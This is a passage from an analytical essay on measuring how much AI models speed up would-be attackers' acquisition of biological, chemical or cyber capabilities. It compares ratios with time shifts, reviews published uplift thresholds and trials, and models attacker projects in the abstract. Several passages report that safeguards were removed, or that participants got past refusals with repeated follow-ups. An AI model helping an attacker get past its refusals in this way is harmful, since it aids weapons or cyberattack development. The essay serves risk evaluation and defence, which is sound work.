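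This matters most for capabilities that everyone in question would acquire eventually. The chances with and without the tool then both approach 100 per cent, so by a late enough date the tool has made no difference to who has the capability. It only changes when they acquire it. Adding up the extra probability over every year (the area between the two curves) still gives exactly five years, which is the difference in mean time.

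How much the risk difference depends on when it is measured is even clearer for projects with a fixed length. Suppose a group would certainly finish in month 24 without a tool and in month 12 with it. The risk difference is zero in month 6, so a trial that stopped then would show no effect. It is 100 percentage points in month 18 and zero again in month 30.

For these cases, a difference in time is the better measure. It cannot be calculated for actors who would never succeed without the tool, because they have no baseline date, but an analyst can solve this by counting only the time within a fixed period. In the table's example, the actor spends an average of 6.3 of the first ten years without the capability if there is no tool, and 4.3 if there is one. The tool therefore shortens this time by an average of two years, a figure that stays finite even when some actors never acquire the capability.

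### The ceiling on ratios

A probability can't exceed 100 per cent, so a risk ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ p₀. An actor who starts at a 1 per cent chance of success could in principle improve it a hundredfold, but one who starts at 50 per cent can at most double it, and one who starts at 80 per cent can multiply it by at most 1.25. Raising that last actor to 95 per cent gives a risk ratio of about 1.2, which looks small even though the chance of failure has dropped from one in five to one in twenty. The hazard ratio, which has no such ceiling, is about 1.9.

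Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring harmful uplift mainly as a ratio, dividing performance with AI by performance without it. They argue that a ratio is easy to understand and has no units, so readers can compare results from tasks scored in quite different ways. When the unaided score is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the tool has created a new capability. For planning a trial, they suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

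Comparing ratios across tasks is less reliable than it looks, because the highest possible ratio differs from task to task. If unaided participants score above 20 per cent, the ratio cannot reach 5, so there is no point designing a trial to detect a ratio that high. If the unaided chance of success is zero, the ratio is infinite whether the tool raises that chance to one in a million or to certainty. A small trial can also produce an infinite ratio by accident, since a control group of ten people with no successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent.

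### Ratios as thresholds

Anthropic has published the most explicit thresholds of this kind. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 document released with the models to describe their abilities and safeguards, Anthropic stated that an uplift of 5 times or more in planning a biological weapon would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Novices with only the internet scored an average of 25 per cent when their plans were graded. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, an uplift of 2.53 times. With Sonnet 4, the score was 42 per cent, an uplift of 1.70 times.

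The control group in that trial scored 25 per cent, so even perfect scores with the model would have given a ratio of only 4, below the 5-times threshold. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but the phrase is ambiguous. If it means the difference between the average scores, that threshold was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 75 percentage points, or 0.75.

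The lower line had a different weakness, which was that a small error in the control score could push a result past it. Had the control group averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the ratio for Opus 4 would have passed 2.8. Anthropic gave that control score a margin of 13 points on either side, so a three-point change is well within the margin of error. The difference between the scores is less sensitive, because a three-point error in the control score changes it by only three points.

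The figure of 2.53 compares marks on written plans, so it is not a risk ratio. Every participant made at least one critical error, so the chance of real success could have been close to zero in both groups. Doubling the marks does not necessarily double the chance of success, and the marks don't measure how many months sooner an actor would acquire the capability.

The 2.53 result was below both thresholds, so it was not enough to trigger Anthropic's stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. *Bioweapon.AI*, a long essay on the history of biological weapons, gets the sequence of events right but wrongly treats the result as sufficient. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was too close to the thresholds to rule out the need for the protections, and biodefence specialists who questioned the model had separately found substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic later described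 the decision as precautionary. That seems a reasonable way to use such a noisy figure, though it also means that the published threshold did not determine the decision.

A trial with PhD-level experts shows the combined effect of the ceiling and the horizon. The experts had to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Before testing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered that it would consider an uplift above 2 times an important signal, though it also called this threshold highly conservative. The uplift was 1.97 times, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4 in an earlier trial.

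| | Opus 4 trial | Opus 4.5 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 2 days | 4 days |
| Average score with the model | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Control score implied by the ratio | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ratio | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Difference | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Between the two trials, the ratio rose by 8 per cent and the difference by nearly half, so the model's advantage grew a little or a lot depending on the measure. Both groups had twice as long in the later trial, which helped the control group and so held the ratio down. This change also makes it hard to say how much of the growth was due to the model.

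Few other companies have had such numbers to set a threshold against. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. (OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, by then more than a year old, is not in the list.)

### From ratios to words

Anthropic's current thresholds for weapons contain no uplift ratio. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model crosses a higher threshold, for new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes,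 the world might have hundreds of these leading specialists, and the baseline for comparison might be a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

Other developers also use words rather than numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and Google's to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". They complain that companies test these promises in incompatible ways.

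A threshold stated in words avoids the ceiling, but it leaves open how much help is significant. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave significant help under a very literal reading of its threshold for new weapons at the time, because they made people generally more productive. Anthropic revised that threshold the following month, according to its version history of the policy.

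A rating scale has now replaced the ratio. Experts score a model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of the lower capability. It treated a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three, as a sign of the higher one. The median was 2 and no expert gave a 4. A 2 means, among other things, that the model "saves expert meaningful time". This is closer to a time shift than a ratio of marks is, but the scale doesn't specify how much time is saved.

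The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does keep a numerical ratio for a different danger, the automation of AI research. One of its tests is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate, a time ratio of 0.5. A ratio works there because AI research would progress even without AI help, so the help changes only its speed. A similar definition would suit any weapons capability that a given group would eventually reach on its own.

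### Which attackers deserve most attention

Much of the dispute over whether to worry about novices, mid-level actors or states comes from people using different measures, although some of it is about evidence.

Early safety frameworks focused first on novices. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that Anthropic designed its Level 3 threshold around people with basic technical backgrounds. The argument for this focus is that such people are numerous and that lack of knowledge is a large part of what stops them. Past cases give it some support. According to *Bioweapon.AI*, the largest bioterrorist attack in US history, in which the Rajneeshee cult poisoned 751 people in Oregon in 1984, required no more medical expertise than a nurse has. In two later plots, people with little training produced the poison ricin before the authorities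 stopped them. But none of these cases came anywhere near a pandemic, and the cult also had money and a laboratory.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist, argues that the focus on novices was a mistake. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in January 2026, he suggested it arose partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. He thinks mid-level actors gain most, such as a capable individual with a PhD or a moderately skilled group. Wiblin illustrates this with an S-shaped curve of success against expertise. The least expert people fail even with help and the most expert succeed without it, so help makes the most difference to those in between.

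That argument depends on measuring differences. Suppose a tool triples everyone's odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Tripling the odds is one simple way to move people along an S-curve.

| Starting point | With the tool | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (novice) | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 3.0 |
| 40% (mid-level) | 67% | 27 points | 1.7 |
| 98% (top expert) | 99.3% | 1.3 points | 1.01 |

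The mid-skilled actor has by far the largest risk difference, but the novice has the highest risk ratio. Two readers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same curve about who gains most, depending on which measure they use.

The evidence for Moulange's view is mixed. He cites the rising results in Anthropic's trials with PhDs, and says that researchers have looked for uplift among novices but haven't really found it. Yet in Anthropic's trials of Opus 4, novices gained 38 points (a ratio of 2.53), while PhDs gained 22 points (a ratio of 1.82). The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that novices gain more, but it doesn't support the claim that they gain less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on computer-based biology tasks. His case is stronger for physical work, where the same review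 reports no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

The history of failed attacks also suggests that the tool would help moderately capable actors most. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories and studied several biological agents, but its 1993 anthrax attack in Tokyo harmed nobody. *Bioweapon.AI* attributes each of the cult's technical failures to a lack of specialist knowledge, which advice might supply. A handful of cases chosen by one essay can't establish a rate, but Aum fits the steep part of the curve better than a lone beginner does.

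States are near the top of the curve for weapons they have already built, and the time shift for those weapons is zero. One estimate in *Bioweapon.AI* puts the Soviet biological programme at 25,000 to 32,000 employees, and an organisation of that size gains little from advice that any good virologist could give. But Moulange and others who worry about states argue that AI could help them build something worse. Moulange also notes that the US State Department believes Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons. A worse weapon is a separate capability with its own baseline date, and even a state may be in the middle of the curve for it. Wiblin similarly observes that on the hardest projects, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to help, while novices might gain most on the crudest attacks.

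Which attackers gain the most depends on the task, so a ranking that ignores the task isn't very useful. In cyber security, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* modelled nine kinds of attack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users, which at least keeps readers from applying a large ratio among novices to everyone else.

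For the strongest models, the practical question is now how much they help people with more expertise than novices. Anthropic already treats these models as able to help novices significantly and restricts them accordingly, so another trial with novices would probably not change its decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company's assessment now depends on whether a model can replace or speed up experts, and calls for larger evaluations with human participants. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than before. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

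The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that hints at what that help might look like. Anthropic asked five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an AI specialist, to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't be used to calculate absolute or relative uplift.

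## Measuring the speed-up in controlled trials

In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have the tool with similar people who do not, a comparison that Anthropic's crop-disease exercise lacked. Such trials are the most direct evidence of how much a tool speeds people up, but so far they have given better evidence on how many people succeed than on how quickly they do.

### How a trial works

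*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. The trial tested whether AI models helped 153 beginners with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in summer 2025 with harmless materials.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more able than people who don't. In a large enough trial, random assignment spreads those qualities evenly between the groups, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the tool.

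The internet-only group is the control group and represents the world without the tool. Active Site blocked every AI service it knew of for this group, including the AI summaries in search engines, so the trial used a no-AI baseline.

Everyone attempted the same five tasks without instruction, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, but the participants knew whether they had AI, so expectations may account for part of any difference. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards.

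### People who run out of time

Some participants will not have succeeded when a trial ends. For someone still working on day 50, we know only that the time needed is more than 50 days. Statisticians call such a time "censored". Leaving these people out distorts the comparison, because a tool can change who finishes as well as how fast they finish.

Here is an invented trial with a 50-day limit and five people in each group.

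| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which people finished | 20, 40 | 20, 30, 40, 48 |
| Unfinished on day 50 | 3 people | 1 person |
| Average among finishers | 30 days | 34.5 days |
| Day by which half had finished | Not reached | 40 |
| Restricted mean | 42 days | 37.6 days |

The restricted mean is the average time people spent without success up to a fixed day. It includes everyone in the trial, and here each person who didn't finish counts as 50 days. By that measure, the tool saved 4.4 days. Averaging only the people who finished makes the tool seem to slow people down by 4.5 days, because twice as many people finished with the tool as without it, and the later finishes raised the average.

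People who leave early need a further step. A survival curve shows the share of participants who have not yet succeeded by each day, and the usual way to draw one is the Kaplan–Meier method:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each day up to t on which somebody succeeds has its own bracket. In each bracket, n is the number of people still trying just before that day's successes, and d is the number who succeed that day. The restricted mean is the area under the curve up to the fixed day.

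Suppose one of the people without the tool who didn't finish leaves the trial on day 30. The curve still drops to 4/5 on day 20. On day 40 only three people are still trying and one of them succeeds, so the curve drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 per cent, instead of 60 per cent. The restricted mean falls from 42 days to 41.3. The method assumes that the person who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If they left because they were making no progress, 41.3 days is too low.

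### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site's main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of completion by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

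The times are more informative for some tasks than for others. In this table, "window" means the number of days over which Hong and colleagues measured each restricted mean. The window varies partly because they released some tasks later.

| Task | Window | Internet only | With AI | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 53.2 days | 14.5 | 11.3 | 3.3 days sooner |
| Cell culture | 53.2 days | 39.3 | 33.3 | 6.0 days sooner |
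| DNA assembly | 44.4 days | 41.8 | 42.2 | 0.4 days later |
| Virus production | 39.4 days | 37.0 | 35.6 | 1.4 days sooner |
| RNA measurement | 23.4 days | 22.9 | 22.1 | 0.8 days sooner |
| All three core tasks | 53.0 days | 51.9 | 52.0 | 0.1 days later |

Only the cell-culture difference is statistically significant, with an interval of 1 to 11 days. It still calls for some caution because it is one of six comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of them and they were independent, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one passed the usual 5 per cent test. But successful participants typically needed three attempts at cell culture with AI and four without it, which is consistent with a real effect.

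A speed-up of 14 days is also defensible for cell culture. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31 and half of the internet group by about day 45. But this difference in medians depends on a single point on each curve, and the internet group only just reached 50 per cent, with 55 per cent ever succeeding, against 69 per cent of the AI group. The six-day figure is the safer summary because it comes from the restricted mean, which uses the whole curve. Participants worked four hours a day, on weekdays only, so six calendar days come to about four sessions, or 16 hours in the laboratory. They also had several tasks under way at once, so Hong and colleagues treat these times as a rough guide to overall efficiency and not as the speed of one task.

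The difference of 0.1 days in the last row of the table is not good evidence that AI saved no time on the whole workflow. About 94 per cent of participants never finished it and were counted as taking roughly 53 days, whichever group they were in, so both restricted means were bound to be close to 53 days. They would have barely moved even if AI had turned a three-year effort into a one-year effort.

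Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated a probability of about 85 per cent that AI helped at all. This is probably the best single number from the trial, although they had not planned the analysis in advance.

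### Faster progress without more completions

The AI group got further than the control group, although it did not finish more often. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step, except the last step of DNA assembly.

One explanation is that AI helps people succeed sooner, but eight weeks was too short to show it. Someone who has reached a late step will probably finish before someone stuck at the start, so a longer trial might have turned the early lead into more completions.

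Another possibility is that AI helped with the easy parts, but the hard parts stopped everyone. The DNA assembly results give this some support. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. If a step like this holds up the project, the days saved earlier may not bring success any sooner.

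The completion figures may also be due to chance, since two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. The trial's results don't show which explanation is right, and the explanations have very different implications for timing, so the trial is not proof that AI leaves the acquisition date unchanged.

The trial's results can be roughly converted into a time shift by assuming that the internet group's chance of completing the core tasks stayed constant after the trial ended. At 6.6 per cent every 53 days, the average wait would be about 26 months of part-time work. The pooled model's risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks would cut that wait to about 19 months, a shift of about six months before rounding. But the model's range for the ratio ran from 0.69 to 2.35, which corresponds to anything from a year later to 15 months sooner. A constant chance is a crude assumption for people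 who are still learning, and the estimate excludes the time needed to obtain a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied. Even so, the wide range fairly reflects how imprecise an estimate from 153 people is.

#### Why the trial was too small

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than the pilot work had suggested. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

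A trial would need about 315 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling, according to a standard sample-size formula. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a researcher among the trial's senior authors, and it occupied a team of four for more than a year. Using easier tasks or giving participants more time may be cheaper than recruiting four times as many people.

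### Hacking against the clock

Cyber attacks are easier to study in controlled trials because the whole task happens on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a trial from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people three simulated attacks, each a chain of linked challenges. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

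| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, relative to finishers without | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Most differences in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI.

Like the invented trial above, the speed figures are weak because they compare only people who finished. The novices who finished a challenge without AI were probably the most able. AI may have helped some weaker novices finish too, and their slower times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was for any given person. The true speed-up for novices could therefore be above 2.2. It could equally be much lower, because when few people finish, a couple of unusually quick ones can produce a large ratio by luck.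 A survival curve for each challenge would be a better basis for estimating a time shift than either ratio.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people either some basic skills or enough encouragement to keep going. In the laboratory trial, AI similarly got more people started on each task. If this pattern holds generally, AI may do more to increase the number of people who make a serious attempt than to speed up those who would have tried anyway. A trial cannot measure that increase, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

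The invented criminal group from earlier is moderately skilled, so the ratio for technical participants is the closer match. At 1.4 times the speed, the group's four-month second stage would take 2.9 months, rather than the one month in the example, which assumed a fourfold speed-up. But the ratio comes from a short exercise and may not hold for work that lasts months. People on long projects forget things, change plans and wait for each other, and none of the trials tested whether AI helps with that.

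### Larger gains on paper than at the bench

The largest uplift in these studies was on tasks that participants did entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. It found the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

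This is much larger than Active Site's 1.42, although both studies used much the same models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The kind of task is a more likely reason for the gap than the models. In Active Site's study somebody had to keep cells alive, while in the other a correct answer on a screen counted as success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* interprets the two results similarly, as a sign that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

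The design was also looser than Active Site's. Ten participants without a science background did most of the question sets, alternating between having AI and not having it, in an order that Zhang and colleagues fixed rather than randomized. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

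More worryingly, the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. If attackers learn to use AI better, the uplift could grow even without new models.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never done laboratory work were asked to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

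After a second attempt, the reported totals were four of five with AI and three of five without. This narrows the gap between the groups, as one would expect if the tool helps people succeed sooner but doesn't determine who eventually succeeds. However, the control group's figures are inconsistent. One person succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two rather than three, and with two the gap would not have narrowed. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so even the correct total would overstate what people could do alone.

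Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and concentrate on describing how AI helps. This is reasonable, because watching ten people closely can show where they get stuck, which a completion rate can't. For example, some participants said the AI's long replies slowed them down. But a description doesn't estimate the speed-up in months, which somebody deciding whether to delay a release will need. It is probably better to do both, by timing every step as well as the final result.

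### Getting the tool halfway through

An attacker may already have a plan when a new tool appears, as the invented criminal group does when it gets the tool in month 6. Most trials give people the tool from the start, so they measure a slightly different speed-up.

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights designed a trial that covers both situations. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little scientific training to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group planned with AI from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Experts who did not know who had used AI then graded the plans. The researchers confirmed a material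 improvement only for radiological attacks.

The comparison for revised plans sets each person's second-day plan against their own first-day plan, so any improvement includes the benefit of an extra day's thought. A group that revised its plans without AI would have made it possible to isolate the tool's contribution, but the people who planned without AI did not come back for the second day. The estimate for a tool that arrives halfway is therefore likely to be too high. It is also an estimate of plan quality, and converting better marks into time saved would require untested assumptions.

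### From volunteers to attackers

Trial participants differ from real attackers. In the Active Site trial, 81 per cent of participants were undergraduates, and all were paid by the hour to do a task someone else had chosen. A real attacker may be more determined, or less competent. A real attacker could also study at home or ask a friend for advice, which participants couldn't do. These differences may affect the ratio between the groups less than the speed-up in months that it implies, which depends on the actual attacker's baseline date.

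Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials about what goes wrong. Several of the problems bias the results in a predictable direction. When members of the control group secretly use AI, the measured effect shrinks. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to occasional use, too few to matter. When participants are new to AI, the trial understates what practised users could do. One interviewee thought a complete novice might gain little at first but much more after six months of learning to use the tool.

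Active Site's data complicate that argument, because participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Extra use alone does not seem to be enough. Still, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, although doing so could have helped them find mistakes. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate the real-world effect.

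#### With and without safeguards

Commercial AI models refuse some dangerous requests, and trials differ in whether they leave these safeguards on. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those people had to follow up at least three times. This must have slowed them down, so the 2.2 and 1.4 ratios probably understate what the same models could do without safeguards. Active Site used models with their safety filters switched off. In the computer-based biology study, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

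Whether a trial should keep the model's safeguards on depends on the attacker being studied. Someone using a commercial service faces its safeguards, so a trial with safeguards on gives the relevant time shift. An attacker who has stolen a model, or downloaded an open-weight one and removed its refusals, faces no safeguards, so a developer that tests only the protected version will underestimate how much sooner that attacker could succeed.

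### Results that go out of date

AI changes quickly compared with how long trials take. METR counted four new leading models that came out during the Active Site trial, and Active Site gave participants some of them partway through. Changes to an existing model can be harder to notice than new releases. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen nominally the same model begin to refuse more requests before a study started.

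By the time RAND published its human trial on 28 May 2026, the main finding no longer described what a novice could do. In RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, using models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Human participants had almost never completed the harder challenges in eight hours, even with a 2025 chatbot.

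The follow-up had no control group, but the earlier participants can serve as a rough one. Most people who failed the harder challenges would have needed more than eight hours, and the agent needed less than one, so the speed-up on those challenges was at least eightfold. That is well above both the 2.2-fold speed-up in the trial and the invented group's fourfold speed-up. However, no defenders were watching the targets, as they might be on a real network.

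OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 is now only of historical interest. Laboratory results may stay relevant longer, since somebody still has to do the work by hand. But the models gave Active Site's participants wrong DNA sequences, which held them back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect on that task.

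Few trials have tested models from the second half of 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Some used an early version of Reflection's Beam model, while the comparison group used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. The trial therefore measured what Beam's release would add to existing AI.

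Because there were so few participants and one was an outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can't establish that by itself, because both could be helping equally, so the conclusion must depend on how poor the plans were in absolute terms. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

METR proposes running a thorough trial about every six months and using quicker automated tests for the models released in between. If a trial finds a larger effect than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls. This works only if a few months of extra risk are tolerable. An open-weight model would need its trial before release, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

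## Turning faster stages into an earlier date

An uplift trial usually measures how much a tool speeds up one task, but an attacker acquires a capability only when the whole project is complete. To estimate how much earlier that would happen, an analyst needs a model of how the tasks fit together, how often they fail and how long attackers keep trying.

### One fast stage in a slow project

A project's critical path is the chain of dependent stages that sets the shortest time it can take. In the invented case, each of the criminal group's four stages begins only when the previous one is complete, so all four are on the critical path and the project takes 12 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 24 months. The tool makes Stage 2 four times faster, cutting it from four months to one, so the group finishes in month 21. The time shift is three months, and the project overall is only 1.14 times faster (24 ÷ 21).

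Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the same answer. If a tool speeds up a fraction f of the original work by a factor of k, the speed-up of the whole project is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

Stage 2 makes up 4 of the 24 months, so f is 1/6. With k = 4, the formula gives 1.14. However large k becomes, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 1.2 here, because the other stages still take 20 months.

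| Speed of Stage 2 | Length of Stage 2 | Project finishes in month | Time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 22.9 | 1.1 months |
| 4 times | 1 month | 21 | 3 months |
| 8 times | 0.5 months | 20.5 | 3.5 months |
| Instant | 0 | 20 | 4 months |

The 1.4 is RAND's ratio for technical participants in its hacking trial, and the 8 is the lower limit implied by its later test of an AI agent. Making Stage 2 eight times faster instead of four changes the date by only two weeks. The number of stages the tool affects matters more. If the tool made all of the group's remaining work just 1.3 times faster from month 6, when the group gets it, the project would finish in month 19.8, slightly sooner than if Stage 2 took no time.

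Slack is how late an input can arrive without delaying the project. The group gets the tool in month 6 but doesn't need it until Stage 2 starts in month 12, so the tool has six months of slack. A tool that made Stage 1 four times faster would have no slack. It would save nine months if the group had it from the start, but only 4.5 if it arrived in month 6, when half the stage was already done.

### Parallel work and alternative routes

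If the group can work on Stages 2 and 3 at the same time, the project takes 12 + 4 + 4 = 20 months without the tool. With the tool, the group finishes Stage 2 in one month but then has to wait three months for Stage 3, so the project still takes 20 months. The Soviet bomb project's uranium shortage may have limited the value of the stolen designs in the same way.

When stages run in parallel, speeding up the slowest branch shortens the project only until another branch becomes the slowest. If Stage 2 originally took six months, the parallel project would take 22 months. The tool would cut 4.5 months from Stage 2 but only two months from the project, because Stage 3 would then be the longer branch.

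But a tool may also make parallel work possible. The group might be doing Stages 2 and 3 in sequence only because the same people do both. If an AI agent took over Stage 2 and worked at the same speed, the stages could overlap and the project would finish in month 20 instead of month 24, even though a trial that timed the agent against a person would show no speed-up.

When an actor needs only one of several routes, the fastest route determines the date. If a group already has a 24-month route, a tool that shortens a 40-month route to 25 months does not change the date. Shortening the 40-month route to 20 months would bring the date forward by only four months, even though it saves 20 months on that route.

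### When failure sends the group back

So far, we have assumed that every stage works at the first attempt. Now suppose the group tests its capability at the end of Stage 4 and returns to Stage 2 if the test fails. Each round of Stages 2 to 4 takes 12 months without the tool and 9 months with it. If every round has the same chance q of success, the group needs 1/q rounds on average. The average project then takes 12 + 12/q months without the tool and 12 + 9/q months with it.

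| Chance that a round succeeds | Without the tool | With the tool | Time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 months | 21 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 36 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 60 months | 48 months | 12 months |

The group saves three months in every round, so the shift grows with the number of failures. (Real groups learn from their mistakes, so the longest waits in the table are probably too long.)

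Fewer failures can save more time than faster work. If the tool didn't speed up any stage but raised the chance of success from 25 to 50 per cent, the average project would shrink from 60 months to 36, saving twice as much time as the fourfold speed-up does. Bad advice can cancel out a speed-up. If the tool made Stage 2 four times faster but its errors cut the chance of success from 50 to 37.5 per cent, the project would take 36 months on average, the same as without the tool. This could plausibly happen, since AI models gave participants in Active Site's laboratory trial wrong DNA sequences.

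### When the tool removes a barrier

Some actors can't complete a stage however long they work on it. Suppose the group has a 10 per cent chance of ever getting past Stage 3 without the tool, perhaps by recruiting a specialist, and a 60 per cent chance with it. To isolate this effect, assume the tool doesn't speed up any stage, so the group finishes in month 24 if it finishes.

The tool does not make any success happen earlier in this example, but it makes success six times as likely. The restricted mean can still express the effect in months. Over five years, it is 56.4 months without the tool (0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 60) and 38.4 months with it, a difference of 18 months. Over ten years, the difference is 48 months.

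Removing a barrier can therefore matter far more than speeding up a stage.

### How long people keep trying

The calculations so far assume that the group never gives up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a model that takes account of people who do. Its actors are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The model has four inputs:

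- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice invests an amount of time t. There is one such curve for the world without the tool and another for the world with it.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time that novices invest before they stop.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from each success.

The expected damage per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

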